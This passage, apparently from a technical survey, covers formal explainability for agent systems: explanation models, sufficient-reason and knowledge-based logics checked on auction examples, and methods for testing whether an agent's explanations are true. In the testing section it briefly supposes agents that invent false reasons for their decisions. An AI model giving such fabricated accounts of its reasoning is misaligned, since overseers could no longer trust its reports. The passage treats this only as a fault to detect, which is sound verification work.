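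Schwammberger defines correctness for internal explanations, her term for machine-readable statements that have not yet been turned into sentences. An internal explanation *E* of an explanandum *X* is correct if it can be deduced from provably correct models of the system (*Sys*) and descriptions of its environment (*Env*), which can include models of human behavior.

In another of her examples, the robot vacuum cleaner stops suddenly. Its internal explanation is:

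```
because(C, and(x2, y2))
```

Here *C* is the emergency stop, *x2* is an obstacle and *y2* is an obscured sensor. Schwammberger starts from this format because English is ambiguous. "It stopped because of an obstacle and an obscured sensor" could mean that both were needed to make the robot stop, or that either would have been enough.

The definition doesn't specify what kind of deduction makes something an explanation. Given a correct model of the coffee agent and the fact that it got coffee in the kitchen, an engineer can deduce that a staff card was available. But getting the coffee doesn't explain why the card was available.

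*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) offers a stricter notion, the sufficient reason, which a model checker can verify. A sufficient reason is a set of input events from a run that together guarantee the outcome, whatever other inputs the system receives. It is minimal if removing any event breaks the guarantee.

One example is a biased program that decides which of two users may use a shared resource. Once user 1 has requested it, user 2 can never have it. Suppose both users request it at every step, and user 2 wants to know why it never gets access. Although the run contains endless requests, user 1's request at the first step is a minimal sufficient reason by itself. The model checker verifies that this reason is sufficient by checking that no run containing that request ever gives user 2 access.

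Frenkel and Rutman Moshe also define a contrastive explanation as a run that is as close as possible to the real one but has a different outcome. In this case, user 1 skips its first request and user 2 gets access at once. They built a prototype and show that verifying either kind of explanation is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, although the time may grow exponentially. Ordinary checks of behaviour over time are just as hard.

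A sufficient reason for an outcome isn't always its actual cause, so it doesn't establish who is to blame. In a standard example in the causation literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. Each throw is a minimal sufficient reason for the bottle breaking, but only Suzy's is the actual cause. An accident investigator would want the actual cause, but a sufficient reason is enough for an engineer who wants to reproduce the outcome.

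### Extracting an explanation model

In the MAB-EX loop, a system searches an explanation model for reasons, but someone has to build that model first. Schwammberger argues that engineers can't write every explanation by hand, because even a vacuum cleaner has too many interacting components and the engineers would make mistakes. She proposes extracting the explanation model from the models engineers have already built to design and verify the system.

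*From Specification Models to Explanation Models* works through this process with a controller for self-driving cars at a crossing. The controller is a timed automaton, a diagram of states and arrows with clocks that limit how long the car can stay in a state. As a car approaches the crossing, it broadcasts its priority, which starts at 0 and rises while it waits. It prepares to turn if its path is clear and no other car has an equal or higher priority. Once it is about to turn, it gives up only if another car arrives with a much higher priority:

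```
p_c ≥ p_E + s
```

Here *p_E* is the car's own priority, *p_c* is the other car's priority and *s* is a fixed margin. Only an emergency vehicle starts with a priority that high.

Each arrow in the automaton has a condition and an action. The extraction process treats the action as something to explain and the condition as its reason, along with any time limit on the state the arrow leaves. By searching backwards from an action, it finds every path that could have led there. It produces five versions of the explanation model:

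| Version | What the process does | Result for a passenger at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| EM1 | Links every action to its possible reasons | The car broadcasts its priority because there is a crossing ahead |
| EM2 | Removes actions unrelated to the purpose of the explanation | The counters for started and abandoned turns disappear |
| EM3 | Removes actions that don't concern this type of recipient | Only starting and abandoning a turn remain |
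| EM4 | Adds knowledge that the system model lacks | The margin *s* becomes the rule that emergency vehicles have right of way |
| EM5 | Adapts to the individual and to system updates | An experienced passenger gets less detail about familiar situations |

Removing whole branches in EM2 and EM3 can't make the remaining branches false. EM4 is riskier because nothing in the automaton identifies an emergency vehicle, so a person has to supply that meaning or a program has to find it in another document. If the operator later gives buses the same high priority, the deduction will still be valid, but the system will tell the passenger there is an ambulance when there is only a bus. TriQPAN's hand-typed criteria have the same weakness.

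### When the system departs from its model

The extraction process assumes that the system model covers every possible behaviour of the system and describes that behaviour accurately. If the model is incomplete, the system can explain only part of what it does, and if the model is inaccurate, the explanations will probably be wrong too. The paper suggests that engineers could use wrong explanations to find errors in the model, but someone would first have to notice that the explanations are wrong.

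In the crossing model, a car that is about to turn can give up for only one reason, an emergency vehicle. Suppose a real car gives up because of a loose cable. An explainer that searches back through the model will still tell the passenger that the reason was an emergency vehicle. The deduction is valid and the model may have passed its safety proof, but the explanation is false. Checking the car's message log would reveal the error, because the log contains no message from an emergency vehicle.

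The model can also become outdated. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* describes explanation models of this kind as an external layer on top of the core system. An update to the core doesn't change that layer unless somebody extracts it again. Extracting it automatically while the system runs may not be possible, because the step that adds meanings may need a human expert. By 2024, Schwammberger and her co-authors had worked through the framework for a driving controller and for digital twins, but she still described it as only conceptual. She also lists explanations for probabilistic AI components as a challenge.

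Engineers can narrow the gap by checking the program instead of a separate model. For agents written in the BDI language Gwendolen, Luckcuck and colleagues point to AJPF, a model checker that examines the code the agent will run. AJPF runs before deployment, so it doesn't slow the agent down. Engineers could use it to prove, for example, that the waste-store rover will eventually believe it has reached its goal. However, the proof covers only the belief. If its positioning sensor is faulty, the rover may believe it is at Waypoint C when it is next to a waste drum.

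### Knowing why, as a formula

A correct explanation inside a system is useless to people who can't access it. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) therefore treats explainability as a flow of information. It uses logic similar to what security researchers use to prove that secrets don't leak, and applies it to prove that reasons reach the observer who needs them.

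Their logic has three main ingredients. One is temporal logic, which describes what happens over the steps of a run. The symbol □ means "at every step from now on", and ◇ means "now or at some later step". For example, "□ (question → ◇ answer)" means that every question eventually gets an answer.

The knowledge operator *K_a* describes what agent *a* knows. The agent can't distinguish two runs if everything it has observed so far is the same in both. It knows a fact if that fact is true in every run it can't distinguish from the real one. For example, if a colleague sees the coffee agent return with kitchen coffee, she knows that a staff card was available, because the agent can't get kitchen coffee without one. But she doesn't know whose card it was, because the agent could have used its own or borrowed one.

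The third ingredient is a counterfactual cause, which the method finds by searching for the smallest changes to the actions in a run that would have changed the outcome. For example, if an agent would have won by bidding one step earlier, its failure to bid then is a cause of its loss.

Finkbeiner and colleagues combine these in a requirement that they call Internal Causal Explainability:

```
□ ( ψ → ∃X. K_a ( X ⇝[Act(a)] ψ ) )
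```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | At every step, |
| ψ → | if the explanandum ψ holds, |
| ∃X. | then there is some property *X*, the explanans, |
| K_a | such that agent *a* knows |
| X ⇝ ψ | that *X* is the cause of ψ, |
| [Act(a)] | where only *a*'s own actions count as possible causes |

A system satisfies the requirement only if it holds in every possible run. "∃X" comes before "K_a" because there has to be a particular cause of the loss that the agent can identify. If "K_a" came first, the agent would only have to know that its loss had some cause, not which one.

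*X* can be any property because no list written in advance could include every cause. Each extra step that an auction stays open gives a bidder another chance to miss, which adds another possible cause.

### Three versions of an auction

In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls at every step until somebody bids, and the first bidder wins. If several bidders bid first at the same time, the model does not specify which of them wins, which works like a random draw.

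Suppose the auction is open for three steps. Bidder 2 bids at step 2, and Bidders 1 and 3 bid at step 3. At step 4 the auctioneer announces that Bidder 2 has won. The requirement applies then because the auction has just closed and Bidder 1 has lost.

In the blind version, Bidder 1 sees only its own bids, whether the auction is open and whether it has won. Since it bid at step 3 and lost, it has to consider three possibilities:

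| First bid by a rival | Effect of an earlier bid by Bidder 1 | Cause of the loss among Bidder 1's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | A bid at step 1 would have entered it in a draw | It didn't bid at step 1 |
| Step 2 | A bid at step 1 would have won, and a bid at step 2 would have entered it in a draw | It didn't bid at step 1 or step 2 |
| Step 3 | A bid at step 1 or step 2 would have won | None, because it was already in a draw and lost |

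The second row describes what happened, but Bidder 1 can't rule out the others. It doesn't know whether its failure to bid at step 2 made any difference, so the blind auction fails the requirement.

The third row is a little odd, because an earlier bid would have won outright, though at a higher price. The definition is based on the smallest change that could have altered the outcome. Here the same bids could have won with better luck, so no change was necessary and the method finds no cause in Bidder 1's actions. Engineers who want to include luck in the explanation can model luck as another agent that flips coins. To meet a requirement that covers this agent's actions, the system would also have to reveal the results of the coin flips.

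In the public version, every bidder sees all the bids. Bidder 1 can work out which row applies, so this auction satisfies the requirement. But it also exposes what everyone else did. Finkbeiner and colleagues write a privacy requirement in the same logic, where *b₂* means that Bidder 2 is bidding:

```
□ ¬K_Bidder1 ( b₂ )
```

Bidder 1 must never know that Bidder 2 is placing a bid. The blind auction satisfies this requirement and the public one violates it, so each version has only one of the two properties.

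The third version is like the blind auction but sends everyone a signal when the first bid arrives. In the example, the signal comes at step 2, so Bidder 1 knows that the second row applies but not whether Bidder 2 or Bidder 3 made the first bid. This auction satisfies both requirements. The public version revealed far more than the time of the first bid, which was all Bidder 1 needed.

This works only with at least three bidders. With two, if the signal comes when Bidder 1 hasn't bid, Bidder 1 knows that Bidder 2 has.

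The privacy requirement also only prevents Bidder 1 from knowing that Bidder 2 is bidding. It still allows Bidder 1 to know that Bidder 2 isn't. If the auction opens and there is no signal, Bidder 1 can deduce that nobody has bid yet, including Bidder 2. If the fact that Bidder 2 hasn't bid is also confidential, the auction house needs a stricter formula, and the signal would violate it.

The coffee agent has a similar problem if it tries to hide Ann's movements by answering that "the office machine was unavailable". Only Ann's absence makes the office plan unavailable, so a colleague who knew the agent's rules could work out that it believed Ann was out, just as Bidder 1 can identify its only rival. The vaguer answer protects Ann only if the agent could also give it for another reason, such as a lack of coffee pods.

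### Checking every possible cause

"∃X" is difficult for a model checker to handle because *X* stands for a set of runs, and there can be infinitely many such sets. No algorithm can check every formula in logics that allow unrestricted statements about sets of runs.

Finkbeiner and colleagues don't need to search for *X* because, under their definition, each outcome has exactly one cause once engineers fix the run, the step and the actions that count. The checker therefore only has to check whether this cause is the same in all the runs that the agent can't distinguish. If so, that cause is *X*, and otherwise no *X* will work.

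The method compares causes by treating each one as a set of action sequences that would still have led to the same outcome. A sequence belongs to the set only if every smaller version of the same change would also have led to that outcome. For each possible sequence, the checker then tests whether it belongs to the cause in all the indistinguishable runs or in none of them.

In the blind auction, one such sequence has Bidder 1 bid at step 2 as well as step 3. If a rival bid at step 1, Bidder 1 would still have lost, so the sequence belongs to the cause. If the first rival bid came at step 2, Bidder 1 might have won the draw, so the sequence doesn't belong to the cause. Bidder 1 can't tell these runs apart, but this sequence alone shows that they have different causes, so the auction is not explainable.

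This turns a question about sets of runs into questions about individual runs, which existing methods can answer. The requirements are translated for AutoHyper, a model checker for properties that involve comparing several runs.

An appendix corrects the paper's earlier claim that the method works for every formula in the logic. When a formula contains "or" after "∃X", different action sequences can satisfy different halves of it, so the checker may report success even though no single *X* works. The corrected claim covers only formulas that avoid this problem, which include every requirement in the paper.

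In the worst case, the memory needed for checking grows as a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), and the tower gets taller as a formula nests more statements about knowledge and causes. The explainability requirements in the paper contain little nesting, so checking them scales polynomially with the size of the system and exponentially with the length of the formula for ψ.

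### Benchmark results

Finkbeiner and colleagues tested auctions with two to five bidders on a computer with an Apple M3 Pro processor and 36 GB of memory. They also added two explainability requirements. External Causal Explainability requires the agent to know the cause among everyone else's actions, and Full Causal Explainability requires it to know the cause among all actions. A system that satisfies the full requirement always satisfies the other two. With five bidders, the results were:

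| Auction | Own actions | Others' actions | All actions | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Fails (7.9 s) | Fails (9.5 s) | Fails (10.3 s) | Satisfied (0.2 s) |
| Public | Satisfied (7.2 s) | Satisfied (9.5 s) | Satisfied (10.3 s) | Fails (1.2 s) |
| First-bid signal | Satisfied (8.0 s) | Fails (9.9 s) | Fails (10.4 s) | Satisfied (0.3 s) |

Bidder 1 can't tell from the signal how the others caused its loss. Suppose Bidder 2 bids at steps 2 and 3, Bidder 3 bids at step 3 and Bidder 1 bids at step 4. Bidder 1 could have won only if none of the other three bids had happened. Bidder 1 learns from the signal that somebody bid at step 2, but nothing about the later bids.

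With two bidders, each explainability check took about a second or less. Each additional bidder roughly doubled the time, because the number of states grows exponentially. At that rate, checking an auction with 20 bidders would take days, and the computer might run out of memory first.

The paper's version of Rock Paper Scissors shows that a system can be explainable without giving any explanations. Players see only their own move and the result. A player who loses with rock can work out that the opponent played paper and that scissors would have won. The checker confirmed all three explainability requirements in about half a second each.

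A popular variant adds a fourth move, "well", which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock no longer knows whether the opponent played paper or well. Scissors would have beaten paper, and paper would have beaten well, so the player doesn't know what they should have done. They still know which of the opponent's moves would have let them win. The variant therefore satisfies the external requirement but fails the other two.

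The largest example is a cooperative coin game in which all players win if their coins match. Each player sees only their own coin and the result. With more than two players, a losing player can't tell whether changing their coin would have helped. To fix this, a player gets an extra signal when theirs was the only coin that didn't match. This satisfies the internal requirement, because losing players can tell from whether they got the signal if changing their coin would have won. But the signal also reveals everyone else's coin to the player who gets it. With 12 players, the model has 4,096 transitions.

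### Which alternatives an agent may consider

The auction paper builds on an earlier logic by the same group. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) applies that logic to a simplified hiring system. A hyperproperty is a property that involves comparing several runs, as the knowledge operator does.

In each round, a recruiter chooses a job (accounting, sales or IT) and a preferred gender. At the same time, an applicant applies with a job and a gender. If both match, the applicant gets an offer. In one version the applicant sees the recruiter's preferences afterwards, while in the other they stay hidden. The requirement is:

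```
□ ( ¬offer → ⋁ K_a ( (α ∧ β) ◇→ offer ) )
```

The large "or" (⋁) covers pairs of attributes α and β that the applicant could have had, and "◇→" means "if this had been true, that might have happened". So whenever there is no offer, the applicant has to know a specific pair of attributes that might have led to one.

Suppose a woman applies for an IT job when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. If she can see the recruiter's preferences afterwards, she knows that applying for sales would have got her the offer. If she can't, then for all she knows the recruiter wanted an accountant. She knows only that she should have done something differently, which isn't enough of an explanation.

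Seeing the preferences doesn't improve her chances in the next round, because the recruiter can change them. So an accurate explanation of one decision can still leave people with no control over the next.

Taken literally, the published formula also requires an explanation at the first step, when there is no offer because nobody has applied yet. No change of attributes could have produced an offer then, so even the open version fails. An engineer can easily fix this by excluding that step, but Finkbeiner and Siber had no tool for this logic that might have caught the problem.

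If the recruiter wants a man, "You would have got the offer if you had been a man" is a true counterfactual, but the applicant can't act on it. Finkbeiner and Siber therefore let each agent have its own rules about which alternatives count. If the applicant's rules exclude a change of gender, even the open version fails for her, because there may be nothing she could have done. The recruiter's rules can still allow the change, so the system can remain explainable to the recruiter.

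This failure is useful to an auditor because it shows that some rejections depend on something the applicant can't change. But the same failure would occur if the recruiter wanted an accountant and the applicant couldn't qualify as one. The formula doesn't distinguish discrimination from a legitimate job requirement, so a person has to decide which it is.

Finkbeiner and Siber prove that checking their requirements is decidable for systems with a finite number of states, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. Their proof translates each formula into an existing logic that can refer to positions in several runs and already has such an algorithm. To their knowledge, theirs is the first checking method for a logic that lets engineers freely combine statements about time and counterfactuals. However, the worst case is again a tower of exponentials, so decidability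 alone doesn't make the check practical.

### What the proofs cover

Both logics need a finite model, and the tested ones are small. The 12-player game has 4,096 transitions because 12 coins can land in 2¹² ways. If the waste-store rover distinguished 50 locations and 100 battery levels, its model would have 5,000 states even without obstacles or radiation readings. Engineers would have to simplify the model, perhaps by reducing the battery levels to "low" and "not low", and the proof would cover only the simplified model.

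The gap between a system and its model also affects these proofs. If the auction house's software sometimes sends the first-bid signal one step late, Bidder 1 will reach a false conclusion about why it lost, even though the proof that the auction is explainable would still be valid for the model.

The agents in these proofs also have abilities that people lack. They remember everything they have observed and the step at which they observed it, know all the rules of the system, and draw every conclusion that follows. A human bidder might forget when the signal came or not realise what it meant. The public auction would satisfy every explainability requirement even if it published the bids as millions of lines of raw data, because an agent in the logic can read them all. Tests with users are needed to establish whether real people understand the information they receive.

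For human recipients, a failed explainability check is therefore stronger evidence than a successful one. If an agent with perfect memory can't work out why it lost the blind auction, no human bidder with the same information can either, whereas a successful check shows only that the information is available.

With privacy, by contrast, if a perfect reasoner can't be certain that Bidder 2 is bidding, a person who sees the same things can't be either. But the requirement rules out only certainty. If Bidder 3 almost never bids, Bidder 1 can be fairly confident that an early signal means a bid from Bidder 2. Bidders 1 and 3 could also share what they know, and if neither of them made the first bid, they would know that Bidder 2 did. To prevent this, an auction house would have to treat them as one agent that sees everything either of them sees, and the three-bidder auction would then fail for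 the same reason as the two-bidder auction.

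## Testing whether explanations are true

Testers of ordinary software usually know what the right output should be. For example, they can compare a calculator's answer with the correct sum. A test oracle is whatever they use to decide whether an output is right.

An explanation is true if it gives the agent's actual reason, but testers rarely have an independent record of that reason. Suppose the coffee agent answers, "I went to the kitchen because Ann was out." A tester can ask Ann where she was, but can't establish whether her absence affected the agent's choice, because everything the tester knows about that choice comes from the agent.

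A false explanation can look exactly like a true one. For example, one version of the agent might rate its plans and pick the best, while another always goes to the kitchen and makes up a reason. When Ann is out and the agent has no money, both versions go to the kitchen and give Ann's absence as the reason.

The coffee agent's contract requires the tester to compare each answer with the decision log. This catches some false explanations, such as one in which a language model added a reason while rewording the answer. But the comparison is only reliable if the log is right, and the log may contain a hand-typed criterion that no longer matches the code. Formal proof doesn't solve this problem either, so testers have to rely on indirect checks. The algorithm from Finkbeiner and colleagues checks a finite model, not the sentences that the running software produces.

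### Replaying the decision

A decision that follows the TriQPAN pattern depends only on its trigger and query results, so a tester can run it again. The tester gives the stored trigger and query results to the same version of the code, then compares the output with the logged action.

If a replayed decision differs from the logged one, the log may contain the wrong action, or the decision may have depended on something the agent didn't log, such as a private counter. A match is weaker evidence, because an agent that picked at random between two plans would match its log half the time on a single replay. Such an agent would match ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so it's worth replaying many decisions.

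The coffee agent also shows why a tester has to recalculate the plans' ratings as well as replay the final choice. The stored query results already include the ratings, so replaying the choice doesn't check them. If a fault had given the kitchen 0.2 instead of 0.3, the replay would still select the kitchen, because the office scored 0. Recalculating the kitchen's rating from the logged factors (0.3 × 1 × 1) would reveal the error.

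Replay can't detect a stated criterion that no longer matches the code. To find one, the tester has to work out which plan the agent would have chosen under that criterion and compare it with the agent's actual choice. Suppose the log still gives "highest applicability", but the program now chooses the cheapest plan, and the one with better coffee if two plans cost the same. Assume also that the shop's applicability is 0.5 when the agent has money, and that the old rule chooses the office if the two tie. The old and new rules then disagree only when Ann is out, the agent has money and a staff card is available, because the shop has the highest applicability but the kitchen is cheaper. This happens in 3 of the 16 situations in the agent's contract, so a tester who tried five at random would miss the error about 29% of the time.

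### Changing the stated reason

Unlike replay, which keeps the inputs the same, an intervention test changes the stated reason and checks whether the behaviour changes too. Winikoff and colleagues suggest running the system on hypothetical scenarios in this way to identify its real reasons.

The table applies the idea to the coffee agent, using the formula from Rodriguez and colleagues. The agent has no money, so the shop always scores 0. A plan that scores 0 counts as unavailable.

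| Plans available at first | Change | Kitchen score | Office score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Remove the staff card | 0 | 0 | No coffee |
| Kitchen | Make kitchen coffee expensive | 0.15 | 0 | Kitchen coffee, as before |
| Kitchen and office | Remove the staff card | 0 | 0.5 | Office coffee, as before |
| Kitchen and office | Send Ann out | 0.3 | 0 | Kitchen coffee |
| Kitchen and office | Do both | 0 | 0 | No coffee |

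In the first row, the agent claims that it went to the kitchen because a staff card was available. It can't go without the card, which supports the claim. The tester should still check that the program handles a missing card properly, because the published code picks the highest-rated plan from a list and might return one even if every plan scored 0.

In the second row, raising the price lowers the cost factor from 1 to 0.5 and the kitchen's score from 0.3 to 0.15. The agent still goes to the kitchen because nothing else is available. A tester would conclude that cost wasn't a reason, even though cost was in the formula.

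That conclusion is only partly right. Cost made no difference to this decision, but the agent did take it into account, and it could easily have changed the outcome. Suppose Ann is in but charges a high price for her coffee pods, so the office scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 and the agent chooses the kitchen at 0.3. If kitchen coffee becomes equally expensive, the kitchen's score falls to 0.15 and the agent goes to Ann's office instead.

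Winikoff and colleagues mention debugging probes as another way to find the real reasons. A probe is extra code that reports what the program does while it runs. In the coffee agent, it could report that the rating code reads the cost but not the distance. The probe shows which values the program used, while the intervention shows which of them made a difference. A contract should therefore specify whether a reason is any value the program used or only one that made a difference. Most users probably don't need to see a factor that made no difference, but an auditor who wants to know whether a bank's software uses an applicant's age would.

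### Changing several reasons at once

The last three rows of the table show a worse problem, which is that a tester who makes one change at a time can reject real reasons. Suppose somebody asks how the agent was able to bring coffee, and it answers that a staff card was available and Ann was in. The agent could still get coffee from the office without the card, or from the kitchen if Ann were out, so the tester would reject both reasons. Yet each made coffee available, and there would have been none if the card had been missing and Ann had been out.

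Testers should compare the outcome that the question is about, which may be the plan the agent chose or the result it achieved. If somebody asks why the agent chose the office, for example, sending Ann out is enough by itself to change the answer.

For a question about the result, the tester has to change reasons in combination and look for the smallest combination that changes the outcome, because a larger one can include irrelevant factors. For example, removing the card, sending Ann out and raising the price together leaves the agent without coffee, but raising the price contributes nothing to that outcome.

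The number of reruns grows quickly with the number of factors *n*:

```
one change at a time       = n
every pair of changes      = n(n − 1) / 2
every possible combination = 2ⁿ − 1
```

The coffee agent's contract has four beliefs that determine which plans are available, so a tester could remove 15 different combinations of them. If all four are true at the start, the agent can get coffee from anywhere, and only removing all four stops it. It still brings coffee in the other 14 reruns, so even a tester who tried removing every pair would wrongly reject all four beliefs as reasons.

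An agent with 20 factors has over a million combinations of them. Testing only single changes and pairs takes 210 reruns. If the agent makes random choices and the tester repeats each rerun 100 times, the total is 21,000 reruns, which take about two weeks at one minute each. For a BDI agent, the goal-plan tree can reduce this work because it shows which plans can replace each other. The tester can block all the alternatives to one plan and then change the stated reason. For example, with the office and shop blocked, removing the agent's access to a staff card stops it from getting coffee.

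Testers also have to decide where to make the change. They can edit the agent's belief that Ann is out, or open her door in a simulator and let the agent notice. Editing the belief tests only how the agent decides. Opening the door also tests perception, but a failure could then come from either the perception or the decision.

### Comparing related situations

Metamorphic testing is another established way to test software without an oracle. Testers check relations that must hold between the outputs for related inputs. For example, somebody testing a route planner may not know the shortest route between two towns, but if there are no one-way streets, its length should be the same in both directions.

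Winikoff and colleagues use the same idea in proposing paired situations, where an explanation should mention something that differs between the two. Suppose a staff card is available in both situations. The agent goes to the kitchen when Ann is out and to the office when she is in her office. If it explains the kitchen trip only by the staff card, the explanation must be missing something, because the card was also available when the agent went to the office.

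This test finds incomplete explanations. The staff card is still a real reason, because the agent couldn't have used the kitchen without it. An agent could also pass the test by listing every belief it had, since the list would always include the difference.

Engineers can add relations that an agent can't satisfy by listing everything. For example, if a tester changes the logged distance to the kitchen, which the formula doesn't use, the reasons in the explanation should stay the same. An agent that lists everything would report the new distance and fail. Rewording the question should also leave the reasons unchanged.

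These checks don't require anyone to know the true explanation, so a program can run thousands of them. But an agent can be consistently wrong. If it always reports that it chose the cheapest plan when it actually chose the closest, rewording the question won't reveal the error.

### User and system stories

Requirements can provide a different kind of oracle. They specify what an agent should have done and under what conditions, but not why it did what it did.

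A user story is a short, informal requirement written from the user's point of view. For example, a drone operator wants drones to explore an area on their own so that they can find victims and notify the operator. In a talk on this approach, Rodriguez says that such a story can be too large to build in one round of development and hard to split from the user's perspective. Engineers therefore refine it into system stories, written from the system's perspective. In one, the drone explores its assigned area to find victims. Others cover detecting and locating them.

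Each story comes with acceptance criteria in a given/when/then format. *Given* sets out the conditions, *when* describes the trigger, and *then* specifies the expected result. A criterion for the coffee agent might be:

```
Given  the agent believes that a staff card is available
When   it adopts the goal of getting coffee
Then   the kitchen plan is applicable
```

Domain experts can read this without knowing the programming language, and a program can check it.

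In *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues (2022) checked stories against a simulation of how civilians behave in a bushfire. Emergency planners use the simulation, and the researchers found requirements that it didn't meet. In one story, a resident with dependents must eventually go to them when deciding how to respond to the fire.

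A check of a log can end in four ways. The story passes if the trigger occurs, the conditions hold and the agent does what it should. If the agent does something else in the same situation, the method reports a strong fault. It reports a weak fault if the trigger never occurs, or if it occurs when the conditions don't hold. A weak fault may only mean that the simulation never produced the right situation, but reporting it is still useful because a team could otherwise mistake an untested requirement for one the agent had met.

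### Turning stories into tests

The method above needs logs from a complete system. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2023), in *A Behaviour-Driven Approach for Testing Requirements via User and System Stories*, made it possible to test individual parts of an agent while developers are still building it. They distinguish four types of system story:

| Type | What it specifies | Example for a rescue drone |
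|---|---|---|
| Goal | When the agent can adopt a goal, when the goal succeeds or fails, and which plans apply | Exploring an area succeeds once the drone has covered more than 95% of it |
| Plan | What somebody should observe when the agent carries out a plan | Sweeping a given area produces a path with certain waypoints |
| Belief inference | How one belief follows from another | A battery charge of 24% means that the battery level is "LOW" |
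| Perception | How the agent responds to new information | The drone acknowledges a new area, adds it to its queue, and starts exploring and looking for victims |

A developer writes test code for each line of a criterion. The *given* code sets the agent's beliefs, the *when* code triggers the behaviour, and the *then* code checks the result. Cucumber, a widely used testing tool, matches the lines to the code and runs them. Rodriguez and colleagues demonstrated this by disabling the line that makes the drone look for victims. The test report highlighted the step that failed.

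They then used a mutation testing tool, PITest, to measure how good the tests were. It makes small changes to the program, each introducing a fault, and checks whether the tests detect them. For the drone, the tests ran 87% of the lines of code. They detected 92% of all the faults and 95% of those in the code they ran.

One undetected fault exposed a gap in the requirements. PITest replaced the success condition for exploring an area with "true", so the drone would mark any area as explored as soon as it checked. The tests still passed because the story required success above 95% but didn't rule out success below 95%. The researchers added a criterion to rule it out.

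The published code also differs slightly from the story, which requires the drone to cover *more than* 95% of the area. The test sets coverage to exactly 95%, which falls just short of that requirement, but it passes because the program accepts 95% or more. The difference hardly matters for a drone, but it shows that the oracle is the test code, and that a developer can make mistakes when translating a story into test code.

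An undetected change doesn't always mean that a test is missing. If the program moves the drone to 0 whenever its position is below 0, changing "below 0" to "0 or below" has no effect, so no test can detect it. Some faults also lie outside the agent's reasoning. For example, finding out that the battery sensor reports the wrong charge requires testing the sensor.

PITest changes the Java code that SARL generates, so it can't easily introduce a fault that swaps the order in which the agent considers its plans. This fault matters a great deal for explanations because, in languages such as Gwendolen and Jason, that order can decide what the agent does without appearing in the log as a reason. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to develop changes specific to SARL, which could include swapping the plan order.

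### Linking a decision to its requirement

All of these tests check what the agent did, so an agent that gives false explanations could still pass them. *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff, 2025) connects explanations to behaviour by including in each decision's log entry the ID of the requirement that served as the criterion. The prototype runs the coffee agent and stores its decisions using OpenTelemetry, a standard open-source framework for monitoring software.

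When somebody asks why the agent selected the kitchen plan, the prototype takes five steps:

1. It finds the record of that decision in the store.
2. It reads the requirement's ID from the record.
3. It looks up the user or system story with that ID.
4. It checks the verification reports to confirm that the decision complied with the story.
5. It combines all of this into an explanation.

According to the published answer, the agent believed at the time that it had no money, that a staff card was available and that Ann was not in her office. The answer then refers to the story that contains the conditions for each plan.

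This improves on a hand-typed criterion because a program can check a story but not the phrase "highest applicability". If a developer changes the code so that it no longer complies, the fourth step should expose the conflict. The prototype also monitors the agent continuously, so developers may learn of a problem before anybody asks for an explanation.

However, an agent can comply with a requirement without acting because of it. The coffee agent's story has three criteria, one per plan. Each specifies when the plan is applicable but not when it isn't, a gap like the one mutation testing found in the drone's story. An agent that treated the kitchen plan as always applicable would therefore satisfy all three. It could answer that it went to the kitchen because a staff card was available, and the requirements check would confirm that it had complied, even though the card made no difference.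 An intervention test would reveal this, because the agent would still select the kitchen plan without a card.

The criteria also don't determine which plan the agent should choose when several apply. In the published run only the kitchen was available, so the criteria were enough to determine the choice. If Ann had been in, the explanation would also have needed a requirement about the agent's preferences. The prototype's example ID is "getcoffee/plan-rating", which suggests a separate story about ratings.

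Rodriguez and colleagues tested the prototype by deliberately adding faults to the system. They report that it detected "a range of seeded errors" and produced explanations that link back to requirements. They don't state in their three-page abstract how many errors they seeded, what kinds they were or whether the prototype missed any. An engineer who needs these details could start with their longer paper, *Requirements-Based Explainability for Multi-agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff, 2025), published that December.

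### Seeding false explanations

Engineers can also test their checks by seeding errors. If they insert a false reason into an explanation, they know it's false, so they have an oracle for that case. They can then count how many of these false explanations the checks catch, as PITest does with faults in code.

The table lists five faults that an engineer could seed in the coffee agent, with the expected result of each check. "Stories" means the three published criteria for the agent's plans.

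| Seeded fault | Replay | Changing each stated reason | Paired situations | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private counter decides between the kitchen and the office, but the answer cites only logged beliefs | Caught if the counter has changed | Can miss it | Caught | Missed |
| The program ignores the staff card, but the answer cites it | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The answer leaves out Ann's absence | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
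| An otherwise accurate answer also cites the distance | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The program never considers the office, and the answer truthfully cites the staff card | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The last row is a fault in the agent's behaviour, and its explanation is true but incomplete. It belongs in the test because a developer would want to find it, and checking only whether the explanation is true would miss it. The intervention test catches the fault in the distance row because changing the distance has no effect, but it would also flag cost in the earlier example, even though cost was in the formula. Only a probe would distinguish the two cases.

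Teams of language-model agents rarely have a formula or a set of plans to check an explanation against. *XAgen* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps people find and correct failures in such teams, designed after interviews with 12 practitioners about their needs. The tool uses a language model to judge the outcome against goals set in advance. This resembles a check against stories, but the criteria are less precise and the judge is less predictable. The judge can flag a poor result, but a good result doesn't show that the agents' explanation of it is true. Having the judge assess the explanation too wouldn't solve this, because a language model can accept a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

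Benchmarks for failure attribution don't provide the missing oracle either. Who&When and TraceElephant don't label the reasons behind each decision, and they contain only failed runs, although successful runs need explanations too.

A benchmark for testing whether explanations are true would have to start with agents whose reasons are known because somebody built them in. The coffee agent could supply a small benchmark. Its contract has 46 questions with known answers, and an engineer could corrupt each answer in four ways to produce 184 false explanations alongside the 46 true ones. The score would need to include both the share of false explanations that the tests reject and the share of true ones that they accept, because a test that rejected everything would score perfectly on the first measure alone.

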